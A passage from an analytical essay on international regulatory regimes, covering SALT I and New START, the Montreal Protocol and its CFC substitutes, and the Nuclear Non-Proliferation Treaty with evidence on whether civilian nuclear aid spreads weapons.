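Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 100 missiles in silos and must aim two warheads at a silo to be sure of destroying it. With one warhead per missile, an attacker uses all its missiles to destroy 50 silos. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80. Missile submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate, which is why some of Kissinger's staff expected deterrence to hold even if the silos became vulnerable.

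### What the freeze changed

Both countries would almost certainly have built MIRVs without the freeze. American MIRVs entered service 21 months before Nixon signed the freeze, and the CIA had found the first signs of a Soviet programme in June 1969. The United States also gave up nothing by accepting the ceiling on silos, because it had stopped adding them in 1967.

The Soviet Union gave up more, though how much is uncertain. It had added about 250 land-based launchers a year between 1966 and 1970, but only 36 in 1972. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), an American briefing paper that defended the agreement, claimed that without it the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines with more than 1,000 missiles in five years. It acknowledged that the Soviet Union might not have intended to build more land-based missiles. Even under the freeze, the number of Soviet submarine launchers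 rose from 503 at the end of 1972 to 849 four years later, partly in exchange for old silos.

According to the Pentagon's history, the agreements made the arms race worse by allowing MIRVs and modernisation. The decision not to ban MIRVs did make it worse, but the freeze itself had a smaller effect. The freeze let the Soviet Union keep more launchers, and larger missiles, to balance the American lead in warheads. Once the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs in the mid-1970s, the American lead shrank while the Soviet advantages remained, which gave military planners on both sides a case for new weapons.

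MIRVs weakened the freeze by letting each missile carry several warheads that could hit separate targets. When the 1922 treaty capped battleships, navies shifted to a different kind of ship, but the new warheads fitted missiles in the silos that SALT I already counted. The American government also foresaw and wanted this, at least until the Soviet Union could do the same. Nixon never meant the freeze to limit warheads, but it failed by the standard of officials such as Smith, who had wanted to stop the arms race.

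### Why the ABM Treaty lasted longer

The ABM Treaty let each country defend two sites, its capital and one missile field, with 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol halved the total to 100. The treaty remained in force for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in June 2002.

One reason is that missile defence was a poor investment. An attacker could add warheads to existing missiles more easily than a defender could add interceptors, and Smith's agency had dismissed a few hundred interceptors as useless against 3,200 warheads. The MIRVs that weakened the freeze therefore helped the ABM Treaty by making missile defence less worth having.

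Both sides also had reasons to want a limit on missile defences before they signed. The Soviet Union hoped to avoid an expensive race in defences and offered a separate treaty on them in 1970. The American system, Safeguard, had survived a Senate vote in August 1969 only because the Vice President broke a tie.

SALT I did not limit multiple warheads on offensive missiles, but an agreed statement to the treaty barred interceptors that carried more than one independently guided warhead. This kept either side from multiplying its defences while staying within the limit of 100 launchers.

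Permitting small defences probably made the treaty easier to sign. The Soviet Union quickly accepted an American proposal to limit defences to the two capitals, because this let it keep the system it already had around Moscow. In August 1970 the United States offered a choice between this limit and a complete ban, and the Soviet Union still chose the limit. The allowance may not have been essential, though, because a year later the chief Soviet negotiator was asking about a complete ban.

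The treaty's long life is weaker evidence than it looks, because for much of that time the defences it forbade would not have worked well against the other side's missiles. At the signing, the United States warned that it might leave if the two countries did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. They did not agree, but the United States stayed in the treaty for another twenty-five years.

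The treaty also removed the main official argument for MIRVs, which was that they could get through missile defences. The programme continued anyway. American submarines carried 2,384 warheads at the end of 1972 and 5,120 six years later.

### From counting launchers to counting warheads

In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford agreed in outline that each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. This addressed the problem of multiple warheads but still did not limit their number. The START treaty of 1991 was the first to do so. It relied on inspectors visiting missile bases, which the Soviet Union had rejected in 1969 as too intrusive.

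Arsenals then fell steeply, though START was only part of the reason. By Norris and Cochran's count, Soviet and Russian strategic warheads fell from about 11,500 in 1989 to about 8,000 in 1994, but START did not take effect until December 1994. By then the Cold War was over and the Soviet Union had broken up.

A treaty signed in 2002 called for each side to have 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads by 2012. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011. According to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026), it allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. This count also left out some warheads, because a bomber counted as one warhead however many it carried, and warheads in storage did not count.

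New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Russia had offered to observe the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that he apparently never replied. On the day the treaty ended, he called for a new, modernised one instead. His administration proposed talks that would include China. The Kremlin said that both sides would act responsibly and recognised the need to start negotiating soon.

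No binding limit has replaced it. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that month that there were no active negotiations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* judged that both countries seemed ready to deploy more weapons. They can do this without building new launchers, by returning stored warheads to missiles that have room for more.

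## The Montreal Protocol and the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so thinning it would cause more skin cancer and cataracts. Every country has joined the treaty. Its members have phased out 99.5 percent of these chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty. Members tightened the treaty repeatedly, whereas the 1972 freeze on missile launchers became less restrictive as missiles improved.

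The Montreal Protocol mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers first used them in refrigerators in 1928 to replace poisonous or flammable gases. CFCs were cheap and stable, and their use spread to air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and microchip cleaning. A few large chemical companies made most of the world's supply, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter of it.

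The stability of CFCs also makes them harmful. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because it comes out of each round of reactions unchanged. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this danger in 1974. Four years later the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, which pumps could cheaply replace, but American industry then blocked limits on other uses. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring.

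### What the 1987 agreement required

The original protocol, published in Britain as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (HMSO, 1990), covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used to put out fires. Richer countries had to hold their use of CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Poorer countries that used few CFCs could delay these limits by ten years.

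The treaty limited production and consumption, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. It weights each tonne by how much ozone the chemical destroys. A country could therefore choose which CFCs to cut first, but gained nothing by replacing a weak one with a smaller amount of a strong one. The treaty did not limit emissions, because nobody could measure the leaks from millions of refrigerators. Limiting production was a reasonable stand-in, since most CFCs eventually escape into the air.

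### How the members tightened the cuts

From 1990, expert panels had to review the science and the available technology at least every four years. Members could then change the schedule for any chemical already on the list, by a two-thirds vote if they failed to reach consensus. These changes bound every member without a new round of ratification. Adding a chemical took longer because it required an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

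The members used this power quickly. These were the limits on the original five CFCs in richer countries, as a share of the 1986 level:

| Schedule | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| London, 1990 | 50% | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The complete ban allowed exemptions for essential uses. In 1992 the members agreed that a use was essential only if health, safety or the functioning of society required it and no feasible alternative existed. Governments had to apply for a fixed quantity, and the members decided each case after their technical panel reviewed it. Most of the exempt CFCs went into asthma inhalers. The exemptions shrank as drug companies reformulated the inhalers, and they ended in the 2010s.

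China and India had few refrigerators and planned to make many more, and they refused to join the Montreal Protocol because it would make this more expensive. In 1990 the richer members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer countries' extra costs of complying, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. They promised $160 million for the first three years, and up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

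### Why the trade restrictions made joining worthwhile

The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. *Article 4* of the treaty (Ozone Secretariat) required members to ban imports of the original CFCs and halons from non-members as of 1 January 1990. Members later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and stopped importing goods that contained them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The treaty also raised the possibility of banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. Members decided in 1993 that they could not enforce such a ban. Non-members that met the treaty's limits could be exempted from the trade restrictions.

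An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Ten identical countries trade with one another, and each gains 1 from its trade with each partner. Giving up CFCs costs a country 5, and the added protection of the ozone layer is worth 1 to every country, including that one. The table gives one country's total payoff.

| Other countries that have joined | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
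| No trade restrictions: join | 5 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| No trade restrictions: stay out | 9 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| Members trade only with members: join | −4 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Members trade only with members: stay out | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Without trade restrictions, a country always does better by 4 if it stays out, even though all ten countries would get 14 each if they all joined and only 9 each if none did. With restrictions, a country does better by joining once seven others have joined. Before that point, the restrictions make joining even less attractive, because an early member loses most of its trade. The treaty avoided this problem by taking effect only after at least eleven countries, with two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

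With the fund, joining becomes worthwhile after fewer other countries have joined. In the example, compliance costs a country 5. If the fund pays 4 of that, the country gains by joining once five others have joined, instead of seven.

*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) traces this explanation to the economist Scott Barrett, who suggested in 1999 that the trade measures had solved the enforcement problem. Wagner, another economist, argued in 2016 that they had also led to nearly universal membership. The example exaggerates their force, because the real restrictions covered only the chemicals and some goods. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, had a great deal to lose and joined in 1992. China and India exported fewer such goods, which helps explain why they held out for money.

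### Whether substitutes already existed

A common explanation for the treaty's success is that companies already had replacements for CFCs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives. The explanation also fits Barrett's 1994 model, in which countries sign environmental agreements only when complying is cheap. If the explanation is right, the treaty mostly required what companies were about to do anyway.

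Companies could save a good deal of CFCs by recycling them and using them more carefully. The best candidates to replace CFCs were HCFCs and HFCs, which have a similar structure but contain less chlorine or none. Chemists had patented some of them in the 1930s, and one, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production. In 1988 American regulators approved it for fast-food packaging.

Refrigerators and air conditioners needed substitutes that no company was ready to sell in quantity. Manufacturers had begun studying them in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981, when they estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. The companies still had to learn whether the substitutes were toxic, how to make them cheaply and how to redesign equipment to use them.

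To test the explanation, Dugoua searched about 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for the names of 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidate substitutes. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one. The yearly counts were low and flat before 1987 and then rose steeply. On average, each molecule appeared in almost 30 more patents and 13 more articles a year after the treaty than before it.

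Research on chemicals in general might have grown in those years, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with hazardous air pollutants such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have many industrial uses but are unrelated to ozone. She excluded three that companies had proposed as replacements for CFCs, and used the wording of the patents and articles to adjust for differences in what the molecules were used for. Because the United States began to regulate these pollutants in the 1990s, she ended the comparison in 1992 for patents and 1995 for articles.

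She estimated the effect in two ways. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the pollutants' counts after 1987 from the change in the substitutes' counts. The synthetic control method compares the substitutes with a mixture of pollutants, weighted to follow the same path as the substitutes before 1987.

| Estimated increase due to the treaty | Patents | Articles |
|---|---|---|
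| Difference-in-differences | 400% | 500% |
| Synthetic control | about 135% | about 180% |

The first method implies five times as many patents as before, and the second a little more than twice as many, which would still be a large response.

The number of patents climbed gradually after governments signed the treaty, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. This suggests that companies had not made the discoveries earlier and kept them secret until the treaty gave them a market. Dugoua argues that they would then have rushed to file patents as soon as governments signed, before a competitor did. Public alarm does not convincingly explain the increase either, since patents grew about as much for substitutes that did not go into consumer appliances.

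Her method can't separate the treaty's effect from that of other events of the same period. In March 1988 scientists attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to a total ban and the United States passed its own law. Her estimates therefore reflect every reason companies had from 1987 on to believe that CFC use would end. They still count against the claim that the work was already done. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans, where a cheap replacement did exist, had produced no comparable rise in research on these molecules.

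Dugoua's account of the treaty reconciles this with Barrett's model. Governments agreed in 1987 to cuts that industry expected to be affordable. Those cuts led companies to do research that made deeper cuts cheaper, so governments could agree to them three years later. Companies also knew that their competitors faced the same limits.

### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont told Congress in 1974 that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they threatened health. It then spent more than a decade opposing regulation. In 1986 the American industry's lobbying group supported an international limit on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

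One interpretation is that DuPont was ahead of its rivals and wanted a ban that would force customers to buy its new products. Another is that it expected American limits and wanted foreign companies to face similar ones. American producers had already lost most of their spray-can business to a national ban, while many of their European competitors had kept theirs.

The events of March 1988 suggest that DuPont did not have a substitute ready to sell. Early that month, its chairman wrote to three senators, refusing their request that the company keep its promise. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was declining over populated parts of the world as well as Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. If the company had already had a substitute to sell, it would have had little reason to refuse the senators.

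Commercial motives still made the decision easier. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and the company was well placed to sell the more expensive replacements. But it had competition from its British rival ICI, and both companies started producing HFC-134a, the main new refrigerant, around the end of 1990.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

By the end of 1995 richer countries had stopped making new CFCs for most purposes, but tens of millions of American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. The United States taxed the chemical at $5.35 a pound, several times what it had cost before the treaty. Plants in Russia, China and India were still producing it, and as poorer countries, China and India could do so legally. Smugglers brought it to ports such as Miami, where customs officers compared the value of the trade to that of cocaine.

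Two features of the treaty made this violation easier. The ten-year delay for poorer countries left a lawful source of cheap CFCs. The limits also did not apply to recycled CFCs, so smugglers could label new gas as used, and customs officers had no simple way to tell the difference.

Estimates of CFC smuggling in the mid-1990s ran to tens of thousands of tonnes a year, a small share of the roughly one million tonnes produced worldwide each year in the late 1980s. In 1997 the members agreed to require licences for imports and exports. Donors then paid to close the sources. In 1999 the Multilateral Fund agreed to give China $150 million and India $82 million to end production, and Russian plants shut in 2000. The old cars also wore out, and new ones used HFC-134a.

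Illegal trade in the newer refrigerants continues. *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*, from the Kenyan broadcaster KBC, quotes campaigners who say that illegal and mislabelled gases are putting technicians at risk across Africa. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed stronger measures against illegal trade but could not agree on them.

### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

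CFC-11 was a common ingredient of insulating foam, and its production was supposed to have ended everywhere by 2010. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in Nature that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Leaks from old foam could not easily explain the rise, because they should have been declining.

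Differences between measurements in the two hemispheres pointed to a source of CFC-11 in the north, and measurements of air reaching Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam makers had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and made better foam. Their legal alternative, an HCFC, was also subject to new limits.

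In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase in emissions to eastern China, using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and a model of the winds. Emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The stations did not detect emissions from the rest of the world well enough to locate the remainder.

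China inspected factories and destroyed illegal production equipment, and by 2019 both Chinese and global CFC-11 emissions had returned to about their level before the rise. At its peak, the increase equaled roughly 4 percent of the world's annual CFC-11 emissions in the late 1980s. The violation lasted several years because governments report their own production, and those reports don't include secret plants.

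Detection depended on a few stations that scientists had set up for research, and this safeguard is weakening. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning from the World Meteorological Organization that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing. The members considered adding stations at their November meeting, mainly in the southern countries that have few, but could not agree on how to run them.

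### Substitutes that warm the climate

HCFCs still contain some chlorine, so the members treated them as a temporary replacement and later scheduled their phase-out too. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. A tonne of HFC-134a warms the climate about as much as 1,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century.

The switch was still an improvement, because CFC-12 is seven or eight times worse for the climate than its replacement. The concern was that HFC use would grow, since demand for cooling was rising quickly and the treaty did not limit HFCs because they do not damage ozone. The harm to the climate was a new harm from a permitted alternative rather than a circumvention, because companies had obeyed the rule and protected the ozone layer as its makers intended.

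In October 2016 the members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and added HFCs to the treaty. The target is an 80 percent cut in consumption by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Richer countries started first, and the Multilateral Fund supports the rest. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that 176 of the treaty's 198 parties have ratified the Kigali Amendment, and that it could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century. Global HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's tenth-anniversary briefing, *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

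The atmosphere contains more of one HFC, HFC-23, than would be expected from governments' figures. HFC-23 is mostly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22. In November 2026, the protocol's members asked their scientists for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily. Some campaigners object to the newest refrigerants because of their links to PFAS, the long-lasting pollutants known as "forever chemicals".

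### The state of the ozone layer in 2026

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to recovery. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica kept the air cold. It covered 10.5 million square miles at its greatest extent. NOAA (2026) quotes a scientist's estimate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at the peak they reached in 2000.

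The amount of these chemicals in the air is steadier evidence. In the Antarctic stratosphere, it has fallen about a third of the way from its peak to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Recovery is slow because CFCs already in the air last for decades.

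The figure of 99.5 percent leaves out ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, which the treaty exempts. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that the exemption assumed only 0.5 percent of the amount produced would escape. They find that continuing emissions from industry are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Companies that use the exemption are obeying the treaty, so more inspections for illegal production would not solve this problem.

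Funding has also fallen. The Multilateral Fund received a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026. During the negotiations for the next three years, allAfrica reported that the treaty's technical panel estimated the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The members agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million was left over from earlier rounds.

### What depended on few producers and a cheap replacement

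Counting production was practical because CFCs came from a few large plants. The small number of producers also made buyouts possible, as in China and India. Where production moved to small, hidden plants that supplied many small foam factories, governments failed to notice it for years.

Industry's cooperation depended on being able to sell the replacements. The companies that gave up CFCs had the skills and patents to make HCFCs and HFCs, so a ban that ended their CFC sales also created a market for their other products. The replacements cost more per tonne, but a refrigerator contains so little of the chemical that the refrigerator's price hardly changed. The small increase also kept the protocol's fund for poorer countries affordable. If the replacements had come from a different industry, or had doubled the price of a refrigerator, both manufacturers and poorer countries would have had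 more reason to resist.

The trade restrictions depended less on these conditions, but they needed a large group of members and goods that customs officers could recognise. The regular reviews needed scientists who could measure the harm and a rule that let members act on the results.

The treaty faced less favourable conditions with methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill pests in soil. The gas had thousands of users and no single cheap replacement for all of them. Richer countries were due to stop using it in 2005, but the treaty's members had created a looser exemption for cases where a ban would significantly disrupt a market. That year the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. The exemptions then shrank almost every year, and American strawberry growers, among the last to rely on them, used theirs up in 2016.

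## Nuclear non-proliferation and the offer of peaceful nuclear technology

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. It bars all but five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) from acquiring nuclear weapons, and in return promises them access to civilian nuclear technology. Some proposals for governing AI copy this bargain. The offer is risky because the equipment and training behind a nuclear power industry can also help a country build a bomb. The Montreal Protocol's offer did not carry this risk, since the gases that replaced CFCs were of no use for making CFCs.

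### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

In 1946 a US government report concluded that atomic weapons and atomic energy required the same industry. The United States first tried to keep the technology secret, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain tested one in 1952.

President Eisenhower (1953), in his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations, proposed that governments with nuclear material give some of it to a new international agency, which would share it out for farming, medicine and electricity. Whatever they gave would no longer be available for bombs.

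The UN approved the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956. According to Milestone Documents' *Atoms for Peace Speech*, its task was both to promote nuclear power and to discourage the spread of weapons. The agency never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described. The United States, the Soviet Union and others mostly supplied reactors, fuel and training directly to countries of their choice. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) studied more than 2,000 such supply agreements and found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided the suppliers.

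The treaty opened for signature in July 1968. These are its main provisions, from UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text on the site of the UN disarmament office:

| Article | Provision |
|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help other states to make them |
| II | All other members may not acquire or make nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive |
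| III | These other members accept IAEA inspections, and every member exports nuclear material and equipment to them only under inspection |
| IV | Every member has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others with it must do so |
| VI | Every member will negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament |
| IX | A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 |
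| X | A member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests |

Article IV does not say whether the right to nuclear energy includes making nuclear fuel. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so a country can come close to a weapon while claiming to exercise its rights. Some critics call the article a giant loophole. The United States has tried to limit fuel-making through individual agreements. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* describes deals in which the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan promised not to make fuel in return for American civilian nuclear technology.

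### How many countries built the bomb

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he feared that 15 or 20 might have them by 1975. Today nine do. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) puts their combined total at 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90 percent of them American or Russian.

The gap between 20 and nine does not measure what the treaty achieved, because Kennedy was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed. The countries that tried to build a weapon are better evidence. Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted 17 weapons programmes from 1954 onwards. He relied on a list by another political scientist, Christopher Way, and sorted the programmes by whether the country had a power reactor in operation or under construction when its programme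 ended:

| | Acquired nuclear weapons | Did not acquire them |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | France, India, Pakistan, South Africa | Argentina, Brazil, Iran, South Korea, Taiwan |
| No power reactor | China, Israel, North Korea | Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya, Syria |

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain already had the bomb by 1954. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states. Some entries are open to dispute. Scholars doubt that Argentina ever intended to build a bomb, Iran denies seeking one, and Miller thought in 2017 that Iran's and Syria's programmes might still be under way.

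No country has tested its first nuclear weapon while a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but this is weaker evidence of the treaty's success than it seems, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined in 1985, and by 1992 the IAEA's analysts thought it had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

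### India's test and the rules for exporters

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for international inspections.

India said it had kept its promise because the explosion was peaceful. This idea was more respectable then than it seems now, since the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested nuclear explosives for digging and mining, and Article V of the treaty promised members a share in the benefits of peaceful explosions. Article II would have ruled out India's defence because it bans every kind of nuclear explosive, but India had not joined the treaty. India's method resembled redesign, since it described the device in a way that fit its own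 reading of the promise. Canada rejected that reading and ended its nuclear assistance.

The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, published in 1978, require inspections of what its members export. That year the United States went further and made its exports conditional on inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, including any that other countries had supplied. The group did not adopt this condition until 1992. In 2008 it exempted India, even though India had tested nuclear weapons and kept its military facilities closed to inspectors. The United States had urged the exemption because it wanted closer relations with India.

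### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq was a member of the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found a large undeclared weapons programme, which plainly violated the treaty. Miller writes that Iraq was probably only a few years from a rudimentary weapon, and that a war fought mainly for other reasons stopped it.

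In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable nuclear weapons programme in Iraq and judged that a bomb would depend on getting a large reactor from abroad. But Iraq was acquiring the technology to enrich uranium, which can provide material for a bomb without a reactor.

Under the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA adopted in 1997, a country reports more of its nuclear work and lets inspectors visit places it has not declared. The protocol binds only countries that choose to accept it. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had already extended its controls in 1992 to goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, many of which Iraq had bought from Western companies.

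### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to a European uranium company. He took the company's designs back to Pakistan, which based its enrichment programme on them. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold equipment and designs to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

Khan's network relied on moving its business to countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It ordered parts from a factory in Malaysia and shipped goods through Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2003 the United States and its allies intercepted a shipment of parts on its way to Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

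In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every country, including those outside the suppliers' group, to control exports of such goods and to outlaw private trade in weapons of mass destruction. These laws do little where customs officers are few or badly trained. The Council acted within three months of Khan's confession, but about 17 years after his network's first dealings with Iran.

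Innovation helped Iraq and Khan's customers more than it had helped India. The early controls focused on reactors and the plants that process their spent fuel. Miller cites work by Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest skills could make bomb material by enrichment, in plants that are much easier to hide. As enrichment technology spread, it eroded the effect of controls on reactors.

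### Whether the civilian offer spreads weapons

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) argues that civilian nuclear help gives countries both the skill and the temptation to build weapons. If so, the treaty's main inducement works against its purpose. Using his data on more than 2,000 civilian agreements between pairs of countries, signed from 1950 to 2000, Fuhrmann found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced a military threat. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists, and he concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. He also examined India and Pakistan as case studies.

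Miller looked only at power reactors, which generate electricity, and left out training and research reactors. His data cover 1954 to 2000, with one observation for each country in each year. The table gives the yearly chance that a country started a weapons programme, and the number of starts these percentages imply.

| | Observations | Yearly chance | Implied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
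| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |
| Neither | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |

Countries with a working power reactor were slightly less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, countries with a reactor were two and a half times as likely to start one as countries without. That comparison is misleading, because industrial countries are more likely to build power stations and more able to build bombs. After he allowed for wealth and industrial capacity, a reactor was associated with about 40 percent higher odds of starting a programme, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Industrial capacity alone multiplied the odds by about seven.

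In seven of Miller's nine versions of this analysis, energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of seeking weapons, but none of the nine results was statistically significant. As he acknowledges, 15 weapons programme starts in almost half a century are very few, so his study cannot exclude a moderate effect in either direction. It is still evidence against the belief that a power industry is a major cause of weapons programmes.

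The evidence on finishing a bomb is even thinner, and reclassifying one debatable case turns a trivial difference into a large one. Four of the nine countries with energy programmes succeeded (44 percent), against three of the eight without (38 percent). North Korea is counted among those without, although power reactors were briefly under construction on its territory. If it is counted as having a programme, the rates become 50 percent and 29 percent.

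The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measure different things. Fuhrmann studied assistance such as CIRUS, the research reactor that produced India's plutonium, but Miller's definition of an energy programme excludes it. Fuhrmann did find a higher risk after agreements specifically on nuclear power, but more than twenty of the signatories never started building a power reactor. These countries could gain knowledge without depending on foreign fuel.

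Fuhrmann's result may also partly reflect which countries seek help. A government that already wants a bomb has reason to seek civilian technology, and a government with dangerous neighbours has reason to want both the bomb and the technology. Miller tried to reduce this problem by comparing each country's reactors with what it did the following year, but a government can plan much further ahead.

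### How a power industry gave suppliers leverage

Miller explains his result by arguing that a power industry makes a country easier to watch and easier to punish. He tested the first claim on 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. The analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 percent of the assessments of countries with power reactors and 52 percent of the others. But they overestimated it in 48 percent of the assessments of countries with power reactors and 15 percent of the others, so they were right about equally often for both groups. Power reactors seem to have made the analysts more suspicious but not more accurate. Too much suspicion may still be better than too little for preventing weapons. On the second claim, the United States imposed sanctions in 29 percent of the years in which a country with power reactors was seeking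 weapons, compared with 9 percent for countries without them.

Sweden shows how dependence on foreign fuel could grow. It planned its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to produce plutonium for weapons. By 1963 its engineers had concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper. Sweden would have to buy that fuel from the United States, which required inspections as a condition of supply and kept the price low to encourage countries to choose such reactors. If Sweden had then used its power industry to make weapons, it would have risked losing its fuel supply.

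Taiwan and South Korea began their energy programmes after starting work on weapons. At a meeting in 1977, most Taiwanese officials said they had to accept American demands, because nuclear power would soon provide half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada threatened to withhold power reactors from South Korea unless it gave up a plant for extracting plutonium. Both governments abandoned their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. They still had powerful enemies, so their decisions are fairly good evidence that the offer of civilian technology mattered even when a government still wanted a weapon.

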